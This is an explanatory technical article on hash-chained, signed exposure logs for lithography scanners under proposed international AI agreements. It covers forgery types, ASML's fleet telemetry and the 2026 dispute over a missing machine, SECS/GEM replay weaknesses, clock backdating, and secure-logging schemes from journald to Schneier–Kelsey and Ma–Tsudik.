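# Hash-chained, signed exposure logs for lithography scanners: detecting deleted, reordered and replayed records

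## What a scanner log records and how it could be falsified

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. A scanner can keep a log with one entry for every wafer, and an outsider who could trust that log would know how heavily the owner had used the machine. The owner may have reasons to hide this. Engineers have faced the same problem with cash registers, cinema projectors and cameras in nuclear plants. Their remedies include chaining log entries with cryptographic hashes, signing them, numbering them, and requiring the device to answer new challenges on the spot. As far as public sources show, nobody has built or proposed such a log for a scanner under an international agreement, so any account of one is a design reasoned from methods that have worked or failed elsewhere.

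### The scanner and its exposure record

Before a wafer enters the scanner, the plant coats it with resist, a light-sensitive film. The scanner projects the image of a reticle, a plate bearing the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a small rectangle of the wafer called a field. The reticle and the wafer move in step while a narrow strip of light sweeps across the field, hence the name "scanner". The wafer then shifts to the next field, and the sweep repeats until fields cover the whole wafer. Other machines develop the resist and etch the pattern into the material below. Wafers travel in carriers of up to 25, and the plant usually treats one carrier-load as a lot, exposing every wafer in it with the same reticle and settings.

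The two main types of scanner are named after the light they use. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser makes this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Almost every known material absorbs the light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV scanners, which cost $150 million to $400 million each. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners that matter most for advanced chips send 193-nanometre light through lenses, with a layer of purified water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. These "immersion" scanners print coarser features in a single pass, but a plant can make finer ones by exposing the same layer two, three or four times. The Chinese chipmaker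 SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners. An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would miss chips made this way.

A wafer therefore passes through scanners many times before it is finished. A modern 7-nanometre logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. Each log entry records one pass of one wafer, so a finished wafer has 80 or more entries, usually spread over several scanners.

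An exposure record, the entry for one such pass, would hold at least a record number, a time, the lot, the wafer's place in the lot, the reticle's identity and a field count. Scanners and the software around them already produce this kind of data. Alan Weber of the software company Cimetrix told SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, that analysis once done lot by lot is now done wafer by wafer, and in lithography down to the single shot or die. According to SEMI, ASML uses scanner data on wafer focus, alignment and levelling to help find defects. Plants collect this data to raise their own yield. They have no reason to falsify it for that purpose, so it does not need to withstand tampering by the plant itself.

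The running example is an invented scanner with illustrative figures. It processes 200 wafers an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and makes 100 exposures on each. A lot of 25 wafers takes seven and a half minutes. The scanner writes one record per wafer, or 4,800 in a full day. One record per exposure would make 480,000. Its throughput is modest for an ASML machine. Fedasiuk and Torres give 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Fi class of immersion scanner, and a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, which assumes nonstop operation at the lower rate. The invented scanner would reach about 1.75 million on the same basis. The 100 exposures per wafer are also a round number. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 82 of the largest standard fields, which measure 26 by 33 millimetres, and partial fields around the edge add some more.

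Six records from the scanner's first day, which began at midnight, might look like this:

| Record | Start time | Lot | Wafer in lot | Reticle | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 00:06:36 | A | 23 | R-17 | 100 |
| 24 | 00:06:54 | A | 24 | R-17 | 100 |
| 25 | 00:07:12 | A | 25 | R-17 | 100 |
| 26 | 00:07:30 | B | 1 | R-42 | 100 |
| 27 | 00:07:48 | B | 2 | R-42 | 100 |
| 28 | 00:08:06 | B | 3 | R-42 | 100 |

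Lot A ends with record 25, and lot B begins with a different reticle. A real scanner would lose some time over the change.

### Why an inspector might want the log

Most proposals for international agreements on AI work by controlling the specialised chips on which companies train large models, which requires knowing how many chips the world is making. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that six would track chip production and three include inspections of the chip plants, or fabs. Those three are *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). A fourth proposal in the comparison, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute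 Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), also lists on-site fab inspections among its ways of checking on equipment, so the count of three is a little low.

Some proposed measures establish where chipmaking machines are. Al Ramiah and colleagues put EUV scanners in the top tier of controlled equipment and EUV reticles in the second, and would track them with barcodes or radio tags, audits and visits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would register chipmaking equipment and use random inspections to confirm that each machine is in its registered plant and working on its registered production line. The hypothetical treaty in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, requires states to declare their AI chips and the machines that make them.

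Other measures involve checking what the fab produces. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors, either visiting or permanently on site, determine how many chips the fab makes and what kind. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they stay within a limit on the number of chips or make only authorised designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes examining chip designs, or taking finished chips apart, to see whether performance is improving in prohibited ways.

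A scanner could be on its registered line at every visit and still print wafers that never reach the declared packaging plant. An exposure log would show how much the scanner ran, giving the inspector a second count, taken upstream of the product count. Suppose a plant with one scanner doing all the work declares 50 finished wafers a day, at 80 passes each, or 4,000 passes in total. If the log shows 4,800, the other 800 need explaining, since they are enough for ten more wafers a day. The explanation may be innocent, because plants strip and re-expose wafers that came out badly, run test wafers, and scrap others halfway. A discrepancy would therefore give an inspector a reason to ask, but would not by itself prove a violation.

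Existing proposals do not go very far towards such a log. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest treaty text. Its sixth article has an international body monitor chip production and its key inputs from fabrication onwards, halts production wherever monitoring is not feasible, and allows a council to cap annual output. The commentary names EUV machines among these inputs, but the agreement leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart would also track EUV machines and leave the details to future work. They propose cryptographically signed logging for AI chips, in which a chip would periodically save and sign a snapshot of its own memory, but not for EUV machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)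 is more technically detailed than most of this literature, but it deals with the use of chips in data centres and not with the tools that make them.

Aarne and Petrie come closest to proposing a scanner log. They suggest in passing that equipment that makes security processors could be locked against printing any other design until a representative of the international body authorised it. They also suggest that AI chips fitted with their proposed safeguards could log when they were switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain the off periods at inspection. The second idea could easily be extended to scanners, though nobody seems to have proposed this in print.

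SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes signatures and hashes that tie design files, manufacturing data and finished silicon together, so that a buyer can detect a counterfeit or substituted part. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences against sabotage from design through fabrication, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends neutral third-party verifiers. Both address whether a given chip is what it should be. An exposure log is used to check for undeclared wafers, which verifying a chip doesn't reveal, because a genuine chip can come from an undeclared wafer.

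### The parties, and who holds the machine

The operator owns the scanner, has physical possession of it, and may want to hide some of its use. The inspector is the outside party that checks the log. The logging unit is a protected component attached to the scanner that writes and signs the exposure records and holds the signing key. The manufacturer could install the unit and already visits the machine. Fedasiuk and Torres report that DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site in China.

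Most research on secure logs assumes an easier case, in which an intruder breaks into an honest owner's computer. Everything logged before the break-in is true, and the designer tries to stop the intruder from erasing traces of the break-in. The owner wants the log to survive and will help protect it.

Inspectors cannot assume that any part of a scanner's log was recorded before the operator could tamper with it, because the operator has had the machine from the first day, supplies its electricity and network connection, and decides who enters the room. The operator can also interfere with any outside signal that the logging unit uses to keep time, and with any cable that reports exposures to it. Aarne and Petrie draw the same conclusion for AI chips, naming the participating states themselves as the primary attackers. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the most advanced state actors,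 with physical access to the hardware and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks.

No casing is certain to hold against such an opponent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, and should not promise to be tamper-proof. This is a sensible standard for a log. The operator may well be able to destroy records, or the whole logging unit, but must not be able to then present the inspector with a log that still looks right.

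The operator also faces risks from the inspector, who might invent a violation or use the log to learn which customers' designs the plant is printing and in what volume. The log would be of little use in a dispute if either the inspector or the operator could forge records.

### Six tools and their limits

A *hash function* turns a record of any length into a short fixed-length value, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common standard SHA-256. Changing one digit of the record produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. Matching hashes therefore show that two copies of a record are identical. But anyone can compute a hash, so it does not show who wrote the record, and an operator who alters record 26 can compute a new hash to match.

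A *message authentication code* is computed from a record and a secret key. A correct code shows that somebody with the key produced this exact record. But the inspector needs the same key to check the code, so an outside judge cannot tell from it whether the inspector or the other key holder wrote the record.

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The logging unit signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make signatures. A valid signature shows that the private key signed exactly these contents, but not that the contents are true. If someone has mounted a different reticle under the label R-42, the unit will still sign "R-42".

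A *counter* gives each record the next number in sequence, so a jump from 25 to 27 shows that a record is missing. Records missing from the end of the log leave no such gap. Restoring ordinary memory to an earlier state also rolls back any counter kept there, so designers want a monotonic counter, held in hardware that can increase it but never decrease it.

A *timestamp* attaches a date and time to a record, and is only as reliable as the clock that supplies them. For a trusted timestamp, an outside service signs the record's hash together with the time from its own clock. This shows that the record existed by that time, but not that the exposure happened then or that no conflicting version of the record exists.

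A *nonce* is an unpredictable number used once. The inspector picks one and sends it to the logging unit, which signs a reply containing it. Because nobody could have known the number in advance, the unit must have signed the reply after the request. The records behind the reply could still be incomplete.

### The forgeries

Only the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip need an advanced scanner. An operator who wanted to make 1,000 secret wafers could run the other layers on older equipment that no agreement covers. At one pass per layer, the critical layers would need about 12,000 passes on an EUV machine, which would take 60 hours at the example's 200 wafers an hour. Immersion scanners need two to four passes per layer, so the same work would take 24,000 to 48,000 passes, or five to ten days. Removing one lot of 25 records hides only seven and a half minutes of scanning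 and gains the operator very little, so the main concern is forgeries that remove days of work, either in one block or in many small pieces.

Suppose the logging unit only numbers, timestamps and signs each record. This already catches some forgeries. If the operator alters a record, say by changing 100 fields to 50 in record 26, the signature no longer matches. If the operator deletes a record from the middle, the numbering has a gap. To close it, the operator would have to renumber every later record, and each of those would then need a new signature. A hash chain links the records more strongly by including in each one the hash of the record before it.

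*Truncation* means deleting the newest records. If records 27 and 28 are deleted, the log ends at 26, every remaining signature is valid and the numbering has no gap. An inspector who finds at the end of the month that the log stops two days early may be told that the scanner broke down, and the remaining records can't disprove this.

*Reordering* means presenting records in a false sequence, and signed sequence numbers make it easy to spot. *Backdating* is harder to catch when it happens before the record is signed. If the operator turns back the logging unit's clock and then exposes a wafer lot, the unit signs the false time, and the inspector sees work that appears to belong to an earlier, permitted period. The only trace is a backward jump in time between two consecutive records, and an operator can avoid that by letting the clock run slow for weeks.

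In a *replay*, the operator presents old, validly signed records as if they were new. For example, when asked for the current state of the log, the operator hands over the state signed last month. The operator can explain the old dates by saying that the scanner has been idle since. Without a nonce, the inspector cannot tell whether that is true or whether the scanner has kept running and the report is out of date.

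*Rollback* restores the logging unit or its storage to an earlier saved state. For example, the operator copies the unit's memory after record 25, prints lot B, and then restores the copy. The unit then numbers its next record 26 again. The operator exposes some harmless wafers, and the unit signs new records 26, 27 and 28. There are now two versions of record 26, both with valid signatures, and the operator shows the inspector only the later one. Neither a hash chain nor a counter in ordinary memory reveals this, because restoring the copy returns both to matching earlier values.

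An operator with two such versions can also attempt a *split view*, showing different logs to different readers. Inspectors from two countries might each receive a complete, correctly signed history, one with lot B and one without. Each history would pass every test that one inspector could apply alone, so the inspectors have to compare their logs. They can do this without exchanging records by comparing the log heads, the hashes of the newest records, because each hash in the chain depends on all the records before it.

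The last forgery on the list leaves the log untouched. The operator *exposes wafers with no record*, perhaps by disconnecting the logging unit from the scanner for a while, as some lorry drivers have done with the devices that record their hours. If the operator does this for ten minutes just after record 28, the unit writes record 29 when the connection returns, with the right number, the right time and a valid signature. Every record in the log is authentic, but the log lacks completeness, the property that every exposure that happened is in it. About 33 wafers went through the scanner in the interval, yet the log is the same as if the machine had been idle.

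## Scanner telemetry today: ASML's fleet monitoring and the 2026 dispute over a missing machine

ASML already collects data over a network from the scanners in its customers' plants. In June 2026 the company relied on this monitoring to answer a charge that one of its EUV machines had ended up in China, a charge that a treaty inspector might also have to investigate. The monitoring may well have settled the matter for ASML, but an outsider who had only the company's word would have learned much less. The plant's own machine records would have added little, since the protocol that carries them lets anyone on the plant's network forge them.

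### The June 2026 dispute

On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might have reached China. The United States has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019. ASML said the same day that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Reuters).

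US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence for a narrower claim, that ASML had exported EUV-related components and equipment for transporting EUV machines. Loizos (2026) reports in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* that the officials declined to show this evidence to Bloomberg and apparently also to ASML. Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that US officials had voiced similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

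ASML responded most fully in an internal presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which Bloomberg described and Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* summarised. It lists 340 EUV machines worldwide, 314 operating and 26 retired, with none in China. The operating machines communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems. ASML adds that a customer can't dismantle, move and reinstall a machine without the company's help. China's SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but it never left the Netherlands.

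Even one missing machine would matter, because an EUV scanner working nonstop at the pace of the invented one in the running example could print the dozen critical layers of about 146,000 wafers a year. Keeping it working without ASML's engineers and spare parts would probably be hard.

In July, people briefed on the American claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed components could have got there through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Counting complete machines would not show whether components had reached China.

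The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the magazine on 2 July that his government was not investigating. In written answers to parliament dated 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) confirmed that no enforcement action was under way and declined to say whether Washington had shared any information. By October the public argument had moved to DUV machines and the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would block their sale to China and restrict servicing of those already there. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reported that ASML's finance chief said the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines.

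### What ASML receives from its machines

Eduard Gerhardt, a system engineer at ASML, described the monitoring link in *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, his slides for a December 2025 conference. According to Gerhardt (2025), ASML has used a product called secureWISE since 2005. It supports all of the company's machines, including DUV and EUV scanners, though customers may choose not to connect them. Data passes from the plant through the secureWISE network to ASML's service network. ASML's staff can download files on a schedule or on request and view a machine's screen remotely, but they can take control of the screen only if the operator approves.

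The link exists for maintenance. ASML monitors its machines around the clock, predicts failures and delivers software updates. ASML (2026) describes systems that generate terabytes of data, and the company is testing AI tools that search error logs and service records for the causes of faults. From this data, ASML could probably estimate how heavily a plant uses each scanner. It has not published such figures, and its customers would presumably object if it did.

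Gerhardt lists encryption, data integrity and authenticity among ASML's requirements for the link. These protect ASML and its customer from outsiders who might read or alter the traffic, but they don't protect an inspector from ASML or the customer.

### What the count can prove to an outsider

Suppose an inspector trusts neither ASML nor the plants that own the machines, and ASML presents the figures of 314 and 26.

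The total comes from ASML's own list of the machines it has built. If the company had built 341 machines and left one off the list, the other 340 would still all be at their listed locations. There are good reasons to doubt ASML would do this. Loizos points out that the company expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales to China, which one illegal sale would put at risk. But that argument is about ASML's motives, and the telemetry provides no further evidence for it.

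Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Loizos that every machine is either in use with a monitored customer or has gone back to the company in pieces. The 26 retired machines presumably send no data, so the evidence for their return is paperwork and whatever ASML can show a visitor in its warehouses.

For the 314 machines in operation, the inspector would see ASML's copy of the data. Encrypted links normally give both ends the same secret keys for each connection, so ASML could have produced a recording of the traffic itself, just as either holder of a shared key can produce a valid message authentication code. If secureWISE works this way, ASML can't use its recordings to prove to anyone else what a machine sent.

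Telemetry also doesn't prove where a machine is. A network address shows only where a connection enters the network, and an operator could relay traffic from a machine elsewhere, or move the machine and send imitation data over the link. An EUV machine is hard to move because it weighs 180 tons, and deceiving ASML's own engineers this way would be very hard because they know how each machine behaves and visit it regularly. Those visits are better evidence of a machine's location than the telemetry, but an outsider again has only ASML's account of them.

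A scanner may stop reporting because of maintenance, a network fault or a power cut. Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how to interpret similar gaps in footage from their cameras. ASML's ability to notice interruptions would help an inspector only if the company also handed over a list of them, with their lengths and explanations. No such list appears in the press accounts of the presentation.

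Several changes would make the same data stronger evidence. An outside body could receive each machine's serial number as ASML finishes it, and compare the total with the number of mirror sets that ASML's optics supplier has delivered. Each scanner could contain a logging unit that creates its own signing key, and the outside body could register the matching public key before delivery. ASML could then pass on signed reports but could not invent them. If the reports formed a numbered hash chain and went to an independent holder within hours, neither ASML nor the customer could later remove records they wanted to hide. To confirm location, an inspector would still have to visit a sample of machines and have each one sign a fresh nonce on site, and the retired machines would need seals or visits.

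None of this would reveal a machine ASML did not make. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Chinese DUV machines are closer to the market. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that the state-owned firm Aishengna is leading an effort to mass-produce immersion scanners, with five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with the 131 ASML shipped in 2025. An agreement covering DUV scanners would need the same arrangements with every manufacturer.

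### The factory's own event records

The plant also keeps its own records, which do not pass through ASML. Most chip-making equipment reports to a central factory computer, called the host, using a family of SEMI standards known as SECS/GEM. One defines the messages, another defines how equipment should behave, and a third, HSMS, defines how the messages are sent over a TCP/IP network.

When something happens on a machine, such as the end of an exposure, the machine sends an event report. Its code is S6F11, for "stream 6, function 11", and the host acknowledges it with an S6F12. For record 26 in the running example, the report might contain lot B, wafer 1, reticle R-42 and 100 fields. HSMS puts a four-byte length and a ten-byte header in front of this content. Laghari, Manickam and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks and Vociferous Implications on SECS/GEM Communications in Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*,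 set out the header's fields, which are filled in here with invented values:

| Header field | Size | Event report | Host's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | 2 bytes | 1 | 1 |
| Reply flag and stream | 1 byte | reply wanted, 6 | no reply wanted, 6 |
| Function | 1 byte | 11 | 12 |
| PType (message format) | 1 byte | 0 | 0 |
| SType (0 for data, other values for control) | 1 byte | 0 | 0 |
| SystemBytes (transaction number) | 4 bytes | 5126 | 5126 |

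The HSMS header has no room for a signature or an authentication code, and its session ID is only a label that any sender can copy. HSMS requires no password or certificate to open a connection, and it does not encrypt the messages. They are in binary, but anyone who knows the standard can decode them. These omissions were easier to justify when factory networks had no connection to the outside world.

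Standard SECS/GEM features also give the host considerable control over what the record contains. The host chooses which events a machine reports and can switch any of them off. If the link fails, a machine may store its messages until the link returns, and the host can then collect them or tell the machine to discard them. These features are useful in a plant that wants good data, but an operator who wanted to hide a night's work could stop the machine reporting exposures at midnight and turn the reports back on at six, without breaking into any system.

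### Replaying the messages

Laghari and colleagues recorded 20 hours of traffic between a host and a machine in a working plant to learn its pattern. They then tested three kinds of attack on the protocol, all of which worked: cutting off communication, injecting false data and replaying old messages.

In 2022 researchers looked more closely at replay. They wrote Python emulators of the host and the equipment on a SECS/GEM link, and modified the host emulator to act as an attacker. They also examined 24 hours of production traffic and counted more than 14,000 event reports and replies, any of which an eavesdropper could have copied.

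In one form of the attack, the attacker sends the equipment a control message called separate.req, which closes a connection at once and needs no acknowledgement. The equipment drops the real host and waits for a new connection, usually on port 5000. It accepts only one host at a time, so if the attacker connects first, the real host can't reconnect. The attacker can then collect the equipment's reports and send it commands.

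In a replay attack, the attacker copies a message from the network traffic and sends it again later. The only obstacle is the SystemBytes field, a number meant to be different for each transaction. The number increases with each transaction, so an attacker who has just seen 5126 can put 5127 on an old message. The experiment, which used simulated equipment, showed that standard SECS/GEM communication is open to replay. In a real plant, an attacker would first have to get onto the factory network, and at the time there were no reports of anyone having done this to SECS/GEM in practice.

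An operator owns the scanner's network, so it already has access. Suppose an inspector attached a recorder to the cable between the example scanner and its host to get an independent copy of the exposure reports. The operator could unplug the scanner and connect a small computer that sends an earlier day's reports with new dates and transaction numbers. The recorder would collect 4,800 plausible reports of permitted work while the scanner printed something else. Encrypting the traffic wouldn't help if the operator held the keys.

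The 2022 researchers proposed that the sender add a timestamp to each message and the receiver reject any message whose timestamp is too old. This stops an attacker who can only repeat messages exactly. An attacker who can alter the transaction number can also alter the timestamp, unless an authentication code or a signature protects it. The researchers considered signatures harder to deploy because they need certificates, key exchange and more processing. That may be a fair objection for a whole factory's traffic, but a scanner that produces one record every 18 seconds has ample time to sign each one.

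### Synchronised clocks and trusted clocks

A timestamp check also needs clocks that agree. Plant engineers want this anyway, because tracing a defect can mean putting events from dozens of machines in order. SEMI's E148 standard covers how equipment clocks are synchronised and relies on the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which also sets the clocks of most ordinary computers.

In an NTP exchange, the scanner notes the time *t*₁ on its own clock and sends a request to a time server. The server notes when the request arrives, *t*₂, and when its answer leaves, *t*₃, both on its own clock. The scanner notes when the answer arrives, *t*₄. If the network delay is the same in both directions, the server's clock is ahead of the scanner's by

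((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2.

Suppose the scanner's clock is five seconds slow and each message takes a hundredth of a second. The scanner sends its request at 100.00 seconds, the server receives it at 105.01 and answers at once, and the answer arrives at 100.02. The formula gives (5.01 + 4.99) / 2, or five seconds, and the scanner corrects its clock by that amount.

The calculation measures only the difference between the two clocks. If the server is an hour slow, the scanner and every other machine that follows that server will become an hour slow too. NTP has optional security that lets a machine check which server an answer came from, but in a chip plant the answer would come from the operator's server. The host can also set a machine's clock directly with a standard SECS/GEM command.

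An operator who controls the time server can easily backdate records by running its clock slow. Suppose a limit on advanced wafers takes effect at the end of a 30-day month, and the plant's time server runs 2 per cent slow for the whole month. When the limit begins, the scanner's clock is 14.4 hours behind. The operator can keep printing 200 wafers an hour for more than 14 hours, and the roughly 2,900 exposure records will all carry dates from before the limit. During the month, the records would appear about 17.6 seconds apart instead of 18, as if the machine were slightly faster. When the operator later corrects the clock, the jump forward looks like half a day of idle time.

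An inspector who compared the scanner's clock with a watch during the month would notice the lag, provided the operator had no warning of the visit. Without an unannounced check, the date has to come from a source the operator does not control, such as an outside service that timestamps log heads.

### SEMI's newer security standards

The chip industry has begun to take equipment security more seriously, partly because a computer virus infected machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2018. SEMI's E187 standard sets basic security requirements for the computers inside new factory equipment, covering operating systems, network security, malware protection and security monitoring. E191 defines how equipment reports the security status of those computers to the factory.

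Such reports can help a plant find a machine with outdated software before a virus infects it. They would be weak evidence for an inspector because the computer under suspicion supplies them, and altered software can keep reporting the old version number. SEMI is also working on having equipment continually supply evidence of its state. To convince an outsider, that evidence would have to come from a component that measures the software, signs the result, and is as well protected as the logging unit.

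SEMI is working on the security of HSMS as well. Researchers have already proposed protecting each message with either encryption and an authentication code or a digital signature. Another common remedy for an unprotected protocol is to run it inside TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, with certificates for both the machine and the host. Either end could then refuse a connection from a device without a trusted certificate, and would reject a message copied from an earlier connection.

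TLS, however, protects messages only while they travel. Once a report reaches the host, the software removes the protection and stores the contents in the plant's database, where the operator can edit them. If the logging unit signed the exposure record itself, the signature would stay with the record in the database, and an inspector could check it years later.

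## Linux's sealed system log: how a hash chain exposes deletion and where it fails

A signature protects an exposure record from alteration, but an operator who keeps the records in its own database can still choose which ones to show. Computer administrators have a similar problem, because an intruder who takes over a machine usually edits the system log to hide the break-in. Most Linux computers keep that log with a program called journald, which has offered cryptographic seals against such editing since 2012. The cryptography was sound, but for eleven years the program that verified the seals omitted two checks, so a log with forged or missing entries could pass. A scanner log could easily have the same faults.

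### A chain that anyone can recompute

The Linux developers Lennart Poettering and Kay Sievers proposed journald in *The Journal* (2011), citing a recent break-in at kernel.org, the site that distributes Linux's core code. In their first design, each log entry contained the hash of the entry before it.

A three-digit toy hash illustrates such a chain on the six exposure records of the running example. Each record's chain value is the last three digits of the sum of its number, its field count and 7 times the previous chain value. If the chain value after record 22 is 358, then record 23, with 100 fields, gives 23 + 100 + 7 × 358 = 2,629, so its chain value is 629. The log stores this value next to the record. An inspector repeats the calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored values.

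| Log as presented | Chain values the inspector computes |
|---|---|
| Records 23 to 28, untouched | 629, 527, 814, 824, 895, 393 |
| Record 26 edited from 100 fields to 50 | 629, 527, 814, 774, 545, 943 |
| Record 26 deleted | 629, 527, 814, 825, 903 |
| Records 26 and 27 swapped | 629, 527, 814, 825, 901, 435 |

All three changes show up at the fourth value. After the edit, the inspector computes 774 for record 26, but the log stores 824. After the deletion or the swap, record 27 directly follows record 25, and the inspector computes 825 where the log stores 895. The error carries through to the log head, which is 393 in the untouched log. A forger could soon find a false record that fits this toy chain because it has only a thousand possible values, but a 256-bit hash rules that out.

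The forger can more easily replace the stored values as well. Someone who edits record 26 can write 774, 545 and 943 into the log, and the whole chain is consistent again. A critic of the journald proposal raised this objection on the openSUSE (2012) mailing list, writing "Just recompute all hashes" and adding that a modern computer could do it in a few seconds for a log of a hundred megabytes. Poettering and Sievers's answer was to save the newest hash regularly where an intruder could not overwrite it. The critic doubted that ordinary computers had any such place.

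Some recent systems still have this weakness. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI-generated genome designs for dangerous ones, chains its audit log, but the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. According to its documentation, this administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the rest. An operator who holds a scanner's log could do the same. The inspector therefore needs either a copy of the log head kept elsewhere, as in systems that publish it, or a chain that the operator cannot recompute without a secret.

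### Keys that the machine destroys after use

In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a chain of the second kind. An untrusted machine keeps the log, and a trusted machine somewhere else will check it later. They begin by sharing a random secret key, *A*₀. Leaving encryption aside for the moment, the untrusted machine handles record *j*, with contents *D*ⱼ, in four steps:

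1. It computes the chain value, *Y*ⱼ = hash(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, *D*ⱼ).
2. It computes a tag, *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ), which is a message authentication code on the chain value under the current key.
3. It stores *D*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ and *Z*ⱼ in the log.
4. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash(*A*ⱼ), and destroys *A*ⱼ.

Nobody can run the hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks in after record 28 and finds *A*₂₉ can compute *A*₃₀ and all later keys, but not *A*₂₈ or any earlier one. He can forge records from that point on but not the ones before it, a property called forward security. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

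The same three changes now fail even if the thief repairs the chain. In the table, the inspector holds *A*₀ and the thief holds *A*₂₉.

| Change | Thief leaves the stored chain values alone | Thief recomputes the chain values |
|---|---|---|
| Edit record 26 | Chain check fails at record 26 | Tag check fails at record 26 |
| Delete record 26 | Chain check fails at record 27 | Tag check fails at record 27, which now stands in 26th place |
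| Swap records 26 and 27 | Chain check fails at record 27 | Tag check fails at record 27 |
| Delete records 27 and 28 | Nothing fails | Nothing needs recomputing |

After the edit, the repaired chain value is 774, but the tag on record 26 was computed from the original value, 824. A new tag would need *A*₂₆, which no longer exists. After the deletion, record 27 is in 26th place, so the inspector tests it with *A*₂₆. The test fails because the machine made the tag with *A*₂₇.

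The inspector has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey let a less trusted reader send only the final chain value and its tag to the trusted machine, reasoning that a correct tag on one chain value authenticates everything before it. Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that this fails once a thief has the current key. The thief edits record 26, recomputes the chain through record 28 and adds a record 29 with a valid tag. The final tag passes, and the edit is detected only when someone checks the tags on records 26, 27 and 28. Ma and Tsudik call this a delayed detection attack.

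Checking every tag requires deriving every key in sequence. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes this as a practical drawback of the scheme for small devices. It would matter little to a scanner inspector, because the example scanner produces about 1.75 million records a year and an ordinary computer can compute that many hashes in seconds.

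The full scheme also encrypts each entry under its own key, *K*ⱼ = hash(*W*ⱼ, *A*ⱼ), where *W*ⱼ is the entry's type. The trusted machine can hand out the keys for some types and withhold others. A reader who receives *K*ⱼ can read the entry but not change it, because he cannot work out *A*ⱼ from *K*ⱼ. If a scanner's logging unit recorded wafer counts and reticle identities as separate types of entry, an inspector given only the wafer-count keys could count wafers without learning whose designs the plant was printing.

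However, an inspector who can check the log can also forge it, as with any message authentication code. It would be better for a scanner's logging unit to sign its records with a private key that changes in the same one-way fashion. The public key used to check the signatures can stay the same.

### Why the end of the log is easy to cut off

Neither check detects the deletion of records 27 and 28, because any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The recomputed toy chain is then 629, 527, 814, 824, which matches the values stored in the log, and the four remaining tags are genuine.

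Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to detect deletions at its next contact with the untrusted one. It would do so if logging had continued, because the next entry would be the 27th and need a tag under *A*₂₇, which the thief does not have. But if the log stops at record 26, it contains no error to detect. According to Ma and Tsudik, the weakness arises because no single tag covers the whole file and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries to expect.

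Their remedy is a single running tag. For each new record the machine computes an authentication code as before, and hashes it together with the running tag so far:

*μ*ⱼ = hash(*μ*ⱼ₋₁, MAC(*A*ⱼ, *D*ⱼ)).

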